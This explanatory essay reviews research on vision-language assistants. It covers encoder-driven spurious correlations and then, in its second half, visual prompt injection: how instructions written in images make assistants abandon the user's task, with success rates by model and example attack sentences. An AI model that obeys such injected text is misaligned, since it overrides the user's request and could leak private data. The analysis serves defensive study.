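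Suppose "broom" appears in 1,000 of a million captions, and "kitchen" and "beach" each appear in 20,000. By chance, "broom" would share 20 captions with each of them. If it shares 200 with "kitchen", their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3. If it shares only two with "beach", their PMI is about −2.3. "Kitchen" and "beach" are equally common, so the difference reflects only how often each appears with "broom".

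The researchers chose 200,000 pairs of an ImageNet category and another word, and used an image generator to make a picture of each pair. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then had to name the category. Its accuracy correlated with PMI at 0.97 and was 14 points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. The correlation must be based on averages over groups of pictures, because CLIP is either right or wrong about each one. Accuracy therefore rises steadily with PMI, but the 14-point gap is a moderate effect.

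An image generator might draw unusual combinations badly, which would also lower CLIP's accuracy. Qu and Xie therefore pasted small generated pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The correlation was 0.75, with a gap of 10 points, so CLIP's recognition of a real object depended partly on what appeared beside it. Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs edited this way reduced the gap to one point on new edited photographs but made little difference on fully generated pictures.

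### The same pattern in LLaVA

To test whether the pattern carries over to assistants, Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that uses a LAION-400M encoder and compared it with the usual version, which uses OpenAI's encoder. For both versions, they used LAION-400M captions to calculate PMI from the words in each question and its correct answer. The questions came from TextVQA and the more general VQAv2.

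| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Test | Correlation with PMI | Gap between top and bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M CLIP | TextVQA | 0.70 | 15 points |
| LAION-400M CLIP | VQAv2, open-ended questions | 0.62 | 15 points |
| LAION-400M CLIP | VQAv2, yes/no questions | 0.80 | 4 points |
| OpenAI CLIP | TextVQA | 0.76 | 10 points |
| OpenAI CLIP | VQAv2, open-ended questions | 0.73 | 13 points |

A statistic from CLIP's training captions predicts errors in both CLIP and the assistant, which suggests that the assistant may inherit some of its errors from the encoder. If CLIP represents rarely paired objects less well, the language model receives weaker evidence about them.

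However, the language model could produce the same correlation by itself. Its training text includes many mentions of brooms in kitchens, so it could answer "kitchen" when asked where a broom is without using the picture. Testing the assistant with blank images, as Fu and colleagues did for other tasks, would show how much of the correlation remains without visual evidence. LLaVA's own training on captions and questions could also favour common pairs, and questions about unusual combinations may be harder for any model.

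Replacing the LAION encoder with OpenAI's doesn't rule out these explanations. The pattern was almost the same with both, which could mean that both encoders learned similar associations from the web or that the encoder contributes little. Qu and Xie also trained LLaVA with four sizes of LAION encoder. From the smallest to the largest, CLIP's own gap on generated pictures fell from 14.8 to 13.4 points, and LLaVA's gap on open-ended questions fell from 15.8 to 14.0. But LLaVA's gap did not shrink consistently across tasks as the encoder grew, so this is only weak evidence that LLaVA's failures match its encoder's.

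The fine-tuned CLIP model allows a better test. A researcher could build one assistant on CLIP before this fine-tuning and another on CLIP after it, then compare their gaps on the same edited photographs. A smaller gap in the second assistant would be evidence from an intervention on the encoder, but Qu and Xie do not report this comparison.

They also found that LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the words in a question had a high PMI. They interpret this as a tendency to say "yes" whatever the picture shows. But the reported correlation of 0.77 covers only questions whose correct answer was "yes", so better recognition of common pairs could also explain the correlation. Testing questions whose correct answer is "no" would help distinguish the two explanations.

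### Three ways to build a benchmark

Three other benchmarks test assistants directly on misleading visual cues: *MM-SPUBENCH* (2024), SpurLens, and SpuriVerse, which Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They choose their images differently, which affects what their scores mean.

| Benchmark | Source of images | Task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MM-SPUBENCH* | Photographs that CLIP misclassified | Choose one of four descriptions of an object | None without the cue |
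| SpurLens | Photographs ranked by how clearly a cue appears | Say whether an object is present | Photographs without the cue |
| SpuriVerse | Questions that GPT-4o got wrong, plus generated variants | Choose one of several answers | Other questions from the same sources |

*MM-SPUBENCH* has 2,400 questions covering nine types of cue: background, texture and noise, co-occurring objects, relative size, colour, orientation, lighting and shadows, viewing angle, and shape. It uses photographs for which CLIP ranked the right class not far below its first few guesses. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI assistant, then identified the likely cues and wrote the questions. A typical question asks about an object standing beside some toiletries. The right answer is a boot, and one wrong answer is a container for liquids.

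LLaVA uses the CLIP model that misclassified these photographs. LLaVA-1.5 answered 33.7% of the questions correctly with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 50.1% with a 13-billion-parameter one, while the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 reached 74.7%. The largest version was usually right about photographs that had misled CLIP, but choosing between four descriptions is easier than choosing between hundreds of class names. GPT-4V scored 80.9%, and did better on backgrounds (83.6%) and co-occurring objects (85.3%) than on relative size (67.6%).

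CLIP and the assistants fail on some of the same photographs. Without similar questions about photographs that CLIP classified correctly, we cannot tell whether CLIP's errors make an assistant's errors more likely. Yang, Lee and colleagues also point out that an assistant may recognise the object and still choose an answer that describes the cue.

### A formal argument for inheritance

*MM-SPUBENCH* also presents a mathematical argument that a bias in vision passes into the combined model. Let *z* be a misleading cue, *c* the right answer, *x* the core features of the image and *y* those of the text. The argument assumes that the answer is strongly associated with the cue in images but not in text:

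$$
p(z\mid x,c)\gg p(z\mid x), \qquad p(z\mid y,c)\approx p(z\mid y)
$$

It also assumes that the image and text features are only weakly related, and the derivation treats them as independent, even when the cue and the answer are known. It concludes that the association persists when the model has both kinds of input, so that *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*, *c*) is much larger than *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*).

Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule gives

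$$
\frac{p(z\mid x,y,c)}{p(z\mid x,y)}=\frac{p(z\mid x,c)}{p(z\mid x)}\cdot\frac{p(z\mid y,c)}{p(z\mid y)}\cdot\frac{p(z)}{p(z\mid c)}
$$

The first factor is large and the second is close to 1. The published derivation replaces *p*(*z* | *c*) with *p*(*z*) in one step, which leaves out the third factor, and that factor can cancel the first. Suppose the cue appears in 5% of all examples and in 50% of those with answer *c*, and *x* carries no further information about the cue. The first factor is then 10 and the third is 0.1, so the association disappears from the combined data. This happens, for instance, when the text already reveals the answer.

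The conclusion therefore also depends on the cue being about as common with the right answer as it is overall, which is hard to reconcile with the usual idea of a shortcut. Even then, the argument is about how often features appear together in data, and doesn't establish that an encoder relies on the cue or that a language model uses the encoder's output.

### Removing the cue and removing the object

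SpurLens compares assistants' answers more directly, on photographs with and without a given cue. For each object, GPT-4 suggests things that often appear nearby, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks the photographs by how clearly each cue appears. The researchers ask the assistant whether the object is present in the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs, and report the cue that makes the most difference.

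The table shows average results for COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The last two columns show how often the assistants reported an object that was not there.

| Assistant | Object present: with cue | Object present: without cue | False reports: with cue | False reports: without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
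| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

False reports increased by a factor of about 10 to 26 on a selection of ImageNet classes and about 5 to 23 on COCO, though the paper's summary describes the increase as more than tenfold. Even Qwen3.5, the newest assistant tested (released in February 2026), lost 10.5 points on COCO when the cue was missing.

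Choosing the most influential cue for each object exaggerates the losses in recognition. To measure this effect, Hosseini and colleagues put the photographs in random order 16 times and took the largest gap. These gaps averaged 8.4 to 10.6 points on COCO for the four assistants they checked, compared with 14.8 to 20.4 points for the real cues. The real cues clearly had an effect, but selection alone could produce more than half of the reported loss.

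In another experiment, before encoding each picture, the researchers removed the parts that showed the object. The assistants still often reported the object, especially when the cue was present. On COCO, LLaVA-1.6 did so in 40.0% of pictures with the cue and 16.4% without it, but never for a completely black picture, so the surroundings were enough to produce many false reports. The experiment does not show whether the encoder or the language model is at fault. The encoder could represent the scene as if it contained the object, or the language model could infer the object from an accurate representation.

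Better prompts did not solve the problem. Asking for a description first, which had helped LLaVA-1.5 against misleading words, reduced LLaVA-1.6's false reports from 12.5% to 5.6% when a cue was present. But it also widened the gap in recognition between pictures with and without the cue from 6.2 to 17.3 points. Warning the assistant about the strongest cue by name did not close the gap either. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that language alone cannot remove the bias, but a prompt can also fail because the language model does not follow it, even when the encoder has supplied the right information.

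### Testing Qwen2-VL's encoder by itself

Hosseini and colleagues tested the encoder more directly by training linear probes on image vectors from Qwen2-VL. They used 15 ImageNet categories with strong cues and averaged each picture's patch vectors. On average, the probes were 8.2 points less accurate on pictures with the weakest cues than on those with the strongest. The gap for the full assistant was about 6 points.

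The similar averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two systems had their largest gaps on different categories. Across the 15 categories, the correlation between the probes' gaps and the assistant's was 0.25, or 0.48 when comparing ranks. With so few categories, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The experiment shows that both systems fail in this way, but it gives at most a hint that categories with larger gaps for one also tend to have larger gaps for the other.

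The probes may also have learned part of the shortcut from their training photographs. The researchers excluded the most extreme pictures, but the probes could still have learned from the rest to associate each object with its usual surroundings. Retraining the probes on balanced data would show whether Qwen2-VL's encoder had lost the core feature or the probes had given it too little weight.

### Errors collected from GPT-4o

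To build SpuriVerse, Yang, Lee and colleagues collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, then used GPT-4o and human reviewers to find 194 errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain. In one type of error, a model answers that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. For each case, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, and kept the case if at least one of three assistants did at least 30 points worse with the cue.

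This left 124 kinds of correlation. Each has one original picture and ten generated ones with the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions. About a third of the correlations involve co-occurring objects, and slightly more involve an especially conspicuous part of the picture. The 30-point rule doesn't guarantee that every cue is real. If an assistant were right half the time with or without the cue, chance would produce such a difference in about 13% of cases.

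On the original pictures, the best closed model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 37.1%. Two open models reached 37.9%, but guessing would have scored 40.7%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose only questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong for this set. GPT-4o therefore scored only 15.3%, and other assistants may make similar mistakes. On the generated pictures, GPT-4o scored 47.0% and the best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 51.5%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

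Further training made a large difference. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B on generated examples of some correlations and tested it on others.

| Training | Original pictures, new correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original pictures with misleading cues | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

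The assistant applied what it had learned to unfamiliar cues, but it scored 14 points lower on ordinary questions. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that models rely on shortcuts for some of their usual accuracy. Alternatively, the assistant may have learned to avoid whichever answer the most obvious cue suggested, because that answer was wrong in the training examples. This habit would work well on SpuriVerse and badly on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is often right.

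SpuriVerse doesn't reach any of the three grades of evidence for inheritance, because the study did not test the assistants' encoders.

### When the encoder hardly registers a difference

An encoder can also cause errors by giving nearly the same vector to two pictures that differ in an important way. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) found such pairs by collecting pictures whose vectors were similar in CLIP but not in DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. They wrote simple questions about the differences to create a benchmark, MMVP, which covers nine visual patterns, including orientation, quantity and viewpoint.

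This blindness is different from reliance on a shortcut. If CLIP gives almost the same vector to a dog facing left and a dog facing right, it barely distinguishes the two images. When CLIP misclassifies a polar bear on grass, it may represent both the bear and the grass but give the grass too much weight. Balanced training data can teach a later classifier to rely less on the grass, but it can't help the classifier tell which way the dog is facing.

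Blindness can still lead to a shortcut, because a system that receives little information about the core feature is more likely to rely on the background. However, similar pooled embeddings do not prove that an assistant is blind to a difference, because the patch tokens may preserve it.

CLIP and the assistants tended to struggle with the same visual patterns. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), the CREATIS-MYRIAD laboratory's summary of the study, reports a correlation above 0.7 between CLIP's scores and those of assistants based on it. With only nine patterns, however, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. The scores may also correlate partly because some patterns are hard for any vision system.

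Tong and colleagues then interleaved patch tokens from CLIP and DINOv2 in the language model's input. This raised the MMVP score by 10.7% without reducing the assistant's ability to follow instructions, and they found similar gains with LLaVA-1.5. The improvement from this encoder change suggests that missing visual information caused some of the errors. But the language model also received more tokens, and the researchers had chosen the benchmark's pictures because DINOv2 could distinguish them, which favoured this method.

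Adding DINOv2 helped the assistant detect visual details it had missed, but may not make it less likely to be misled by backgrounds or co-occurring objects. The second encoder could also introduce new shortcuts, since other encoders trained without captions relied on the people in fish photographs. Running SpurLens on the assistant before and after adding DINOv2 would help show whether it relies less on these cues.

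## When an assistant obeys an instruction written in an image, is the encoder at fault?

The encoder is probably not the main cause when an assistant obeys an instruction written in an image. An assistant has to read an instruction before it can obey it, so the encoder must have passed on the text fairly accurately. The mistake comes later, when the assistant treats the text as a command instead of as part of the picture. A better encoder could therefore make an assistant easier to hijack, unless developers also train the assistant to disregard such commands. The evidence is indirect, because the main benchmarks compare finished assistants rather than versions of one assistant that differ only in their encoder.

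### Mislabelling an object and obeying a sentence

A typographic attack uses text in an image to make a model mislabel an object. For example, an assistant shown a photograph of a clock beside a sticky note reading "taxi" might call the clock a taxi. If the note instead says to ignore the question and write about taxis, and the assistant does so, that is visual prompt injection. The assistant has read the note correctly and may also have recognised the clock.

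Zero-shot CLIP can make only the first mistake. It cannot carry out a request, so it has no tendency to obey that an assistant could inherit. It can pass on information about what the note says, and an attack of the second kind depends on that information. The chance that such an attack succeeds is

$$
P(\text{success})=r\,o\,c
$$

where *r* is the probability that the assistant reads the instruction, *o* is the probability that it then follows the instruction instead of the user's request, and *c* is the probability that it carries out the new task correctly. Suppose *o* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.9. If a better encoder raises *r* from 0.3 to 0.9, the success rate rises from 5.4% to 16.2%. If training then lowers *o* to 0.01, the rate falls to 0.8%, although the assistant reads as well as before.

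Reading a whole sentence is also harder than reading one word. A system that reads each word correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, will read a 22-word instruction without error only 10% of the time. At 99% per word, it will do so 80% of the time. The calculation exaggerates the difference, because an assistant can often understand an instruction without reading every word. But it helps explain how single words could easily mislead a system that reads poorly, while written instructions hardly affect it.

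Whether an assistant should follow an instruction in an image also depends on the user's request, which an encoder such as LLaVA's never receives. A student might photograph a worksheet and ask the assistant to do the exercise printed on it, while a teacher might ask only whether the same page contains spelling mistakes. The assistant should follow the printed instruction for the student but not for the teacher.

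The language model determines whether the assistant obeys the instruction, and it has learned during training to follow instructions in text. It could learn to treat text in an image as information rather than as a command, but ordinary training on questions about pictures may do little to teach this.

### Replacing the user's task

*Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) measured how often text in an image could replace the user's task with another. Each of the 500 cases had a picture and two ordinary tasks about it. The user asked for one task, and text in a white margin above the picture told the assistant to do only the other. An attack succeeded if the assistant did only the task given in the image and did it correctly.

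| Assistant | Did only the task in the image | Correct when it did so | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 17.0% | 92.9% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 9.4% | 70.2% | 6.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 4.4% | 40.9% | 1.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 3.4% | 41.2% | 1.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.8% | 75.0% | 0.6% |

The first column of results corresponds roughly to *r* × *o* in the formula and the second to *c*. The accuracies for the weaker assistants are rough, and LLaVA's 75% is three correct replies out of four. GPT-4V judged whether the replies, including its own, were correct, and it agreed with a human judge only 69% of the time.

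LLaVA-1.5 was the least likely to obey, although misleading words had roughly halved its accuracy on TypoD. One likely reason is that it could not read the instructions, which averaged 134 characters including the new task. Kimura and colleagues tested the five assistants on questions that required reading text of similar length, and found a correlation of 0.861 between reading accuracy and attack success. With only five assistants, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.99. The best readers, GPT-4V and Gemini, were also better at following instructions in general, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of reading.

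The assistants switched tasks more often when the researchers gave them the same instructions as plain text, which does not pass through the image encoder. The weaker assistants may have obeyed images less often because they read them poorly, but GPT-4V read text in images accurately and still obeyed it less often than plain text. An assistant can therefore be hijacked without misreading an image, and an instruction may even be less effective in an image than in plain text.

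A system prompt telling GPT-4V to ignore instructions in the image and answer only the user's questions lowered attack success from 15.8% to 1.8%. This was the most effective of several prompts the researchers tried.

### Assistants that read the sentence but ignore it

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, the team behind TypoD, later ran a larger test on newer assistants in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025). They started with 2,000 photographs and asked about the kind of object, its colour, the number of objects or which item took up the most space. They added a sentence to each photograph instructing the assistant to answer that kind of question with one particular word. They counted the attack as successful only if the assistant's entire answer was that word.

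The test used six words: "sorry", "unknown", "suicide", "murder", "African" and "Asian". The table shows the success rate for "sorry" and the average for all six, with and without a user request to ignore text in the image. The test of the commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used only 1,200 images.

| Assistant | "Sorry" | Average of six words | Average when told to ignore text |
|---|---|---|---|
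| LLaVA-1.6 7B, 13B and 34B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 72B | 68.8% | 69.5% | 18.6% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 26.3% | 13.0% | 2.7% |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 1.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Ovis2 8B | 9.1% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Ovis2 16B | 39.0% | 42.9% | 0.1% |
| Ovis2 34B | 14.3% | 16.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 90.3% | 86.7% | 28.1% |
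| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 31.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5% | 47.5% | 29.9% |

The small models rarely obeyed the instruction in the image, although they could read it. When the researchers asked them to copy it out, they did so with high accuracy. In terms of the formula, *r* was high and *o* was close to zero. Accurate reading is therefore necessary for this failure but not sufficient, and it does not explain which of the newer assistants obey.

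If LLaVA-1.6 72B started from the same CLIP encoder as the three smaller versions, the jump from 0% to almost 70% must have come from its language model or its later training. Size alone does not explain the pattern, since the largest InternVL and Ovis models obeyed less often than the mid-sized ones.

The results for individual words suggest that the commercial models read the instruction and that a later step determines whether they obey it. GPT-4o answered "sorry" in 60.0% of cases and "suicide" in 0.5%. The corresponding rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 66.5% and 1.5%. Legibility is unlikely to explain these gaps, because the sentences differed by only one word, but safety training or a filter in the commercial service could. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, an open-weight model, answered "suicide" in 79.5% of cases.

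An assistant that mislabels objects less often can also obey written instructions more often. GPT-4o was much better than LLaVA-1.6 7B at naming objects beside misleading handwritten words, but it often obeyed the sentences in this test, while LLaVA never did. If both failures came mainly from an encoder that gives too much weight to text, the same assistants should tend to show both.

Cheng and colleagues also tried the target word alone in place of the sentence, and the word by itself had little effect. Single words had caused large errors on TypoD, but there the printed word was one of the answer options. "Sorry" is not a plausible answer to a question about an object's colour, so the assistant is unlikely to give it without an instruction.

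Legibility did affect the assistants that tended to obey. Between the smallest and largest text sizes tested, the success rate with "sorry" rose from 2.0% to 68.8% for LLaVA-1.6 72B and from 52.3% to 90.5% for Qwen2.5-VL 72B. The encoder and language model stayed the same, so making the text easier to read was enough to increase the risk. *Reading Between the Pixels*, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, likewise reports that attacks on four assistants tended to succeed more often when separate embedding models gave the pictured text and its plain-text version more similar vectors.

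An encoder that reads small or faint text better might affect an assistant much as larger print does. But larger print is also more conspicuous, which may make the assistant more likely to obey the text as well as better able to read it. Most of the assistants could already read sentences that people would barely notice, so a user may not realise that a picture contains an instruction.

Asking the open assistants to ignore text cut Ovis2 16B's average from 42.9% to 0.1% and Qwen2.5-VL 72B's from 86.7% to 28.1%. According to the paper, these assistants encode the image separately from the prompt, so the drops also suggest that the language model is at fault.

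The remaining failures show that asking an assistant to ignore text is an unreliable defence, especially for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which still obeyed in 29.9% of cases. Cheng and colleagues interpret these failures as a sign that assistants give instructions in images priority over those in the user's prompt. That conclusion is too strong, because every assistant that had often obeyed the image did so less often once the user objected, and the assistants in the earlier goal-hijacking test obeyed plain text more often than text in images.

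### Commercial assistants in 2026

Newer commercial models resist injected instructions much better, but their developers rarely report results for text in images separately. They mainly test agents, which are assistants that can run code, send messages or operate a computer for the user. A hidden instruction could lead an agent to send private data to an attacker. Some agents read emails, files and code as ordinary text, while others work through a graphical interface and receive much of their text in screenshots.

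Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in September, include results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The benchmark uses about 1,800 attacks that people devised in public competitions. Anthropic also ran its own tests. The table shows the results most relevant to text on a screen, along with overall scores.

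| Model | Test | Protection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan: graphical computer use, 15 attempts | General classifiers, none specific to injection | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan: all settings, 15 attempts | Same | 1.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Computer use, adaptive attacker | Without injection detectors | 0.07% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Computer use, adaptive attacker | With injection detectors | 0.07% of attempts |
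| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser use | Without injection detectors | 2.64% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser use | With detectors and a check on actions | 0% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan: all settings, 15 attempts | With safeguards | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan: all settings, 15 attempts | Public service, safeguards unknown | 9.2% |

Each Claude figure combines results from more than one model. When a general classifier detected a request related to cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model could answer in place of Fable 5.1. This happened in 23% of the Gray Swan runs. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against older models. The browser attacks appeared either in screenshots or in text extracted from the page, and Anthropic does not report the two separately.

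The denominators also differ, because the Gray Swan figures estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, while the others give the share of all attempts that worked. In the computer-use test, for instance, the attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios, and the 0.07% is two successes in 2,800. An 8.5% chance over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt if all attempts were independent and equally likely to work. They probably aren't, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

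OpenAI's Gray Swan result combines coding, tool use and computer use. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in an internal automated test, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not say whether this test included external safeguards. The card's vision section covers harmful requests that combine text and images, not instructions hidden in an image. Neither result is therefore an estimate of how often Astra obeys text in a picture.

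The 9.2% figure for Gemini comes from Anthropic's card. Google's own paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), describes how Google DeepMind tests Gemini against malicious instructions in data the model reaches through tools. Google reports that training on adversarial data made Gemini 2.5 more resistant, and it also uses separate models to detect malicious instructions. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) argues that developers have to keep working on the problem.

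Assistants sometimes appear more vulnerable to attack in graphical interfaces than in other settings. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable in graphical computer use (4.1%) than in coding (0.3%) or tool use (0.0%). VentureBeat describes a larger contrast in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. No attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but in a graphical environment without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

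But another of Anthropic's tests had the opposite result. A stronger automated attacker succeeded in 56.9% of its attempts in coding environments, or 12.8% with injection detectors switched on. All the successes without detectors were against an older model standing in for Fable 5.1, and the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. The rate is therefore unrepresentative of normal use, but it shows that a modern model can often obey injected instructions when working mainly with code and text. The settings also differ in their tasks and attacks, so comparing them cannot show how much it matters that an instruction arrives as an image.

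The developers' remedies mostly target the model's response to an instruction, or the action that follows, rather than its image encoder. OpenAI, for example, trains its model against an automated attacker while trying to preserve the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks. This fits the view that the main problem is deciding which instructions to follow, but it does not prove it, because a developer may be able to correct a fault in one part of a system by training another.

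### Why undisclosed encoders prevent a direct test

A direct test of inheritance would change only the encoder, which outside researchers cannot do with these commercial models. The training sections of Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards do not name an image encoder, and customers cannot use the companies' services to inspect or replace one, or to check whether two versions of a model share one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) lists vision among the improvements, but better vision could come from a new encoder, a better language model or more training on images.

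An outside researcher can still separate reading from obeying to some extent. The researcher could ask the assistant to copy out the text in each picture, then measure how often it obeys the instructions it copied correctly. The researcher could also give it the same instructions as plain text from an equally untrusted source, such as a web page. If the assistant obeyed the correctly copied instructions more often when they came from pictures than when they came as plain text, something in its processing of images would be adding to the risk. The researcher could not tell whether this came from the encoder, the projector or the language model's training on images.

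With open models, a researcher could run a stronger experiment by training two assistants with the same language model and data but with encoders that differ in how accurately they capture text in images. Suppose the assistant with the better encoder obeyed more instructions overall, but the two obeyed equally often when both could transcribe the instruction. The better encoder would then have increased the risk only by making more instructions legible. A remaining difference on the instructions both could transcribe would suggest that the encoder also affects how strongly the language model responds to written text. Repeating the test after training both assistants to ignore unauthorised instructions would show whether a developer can keep the better encoder without the added risk.
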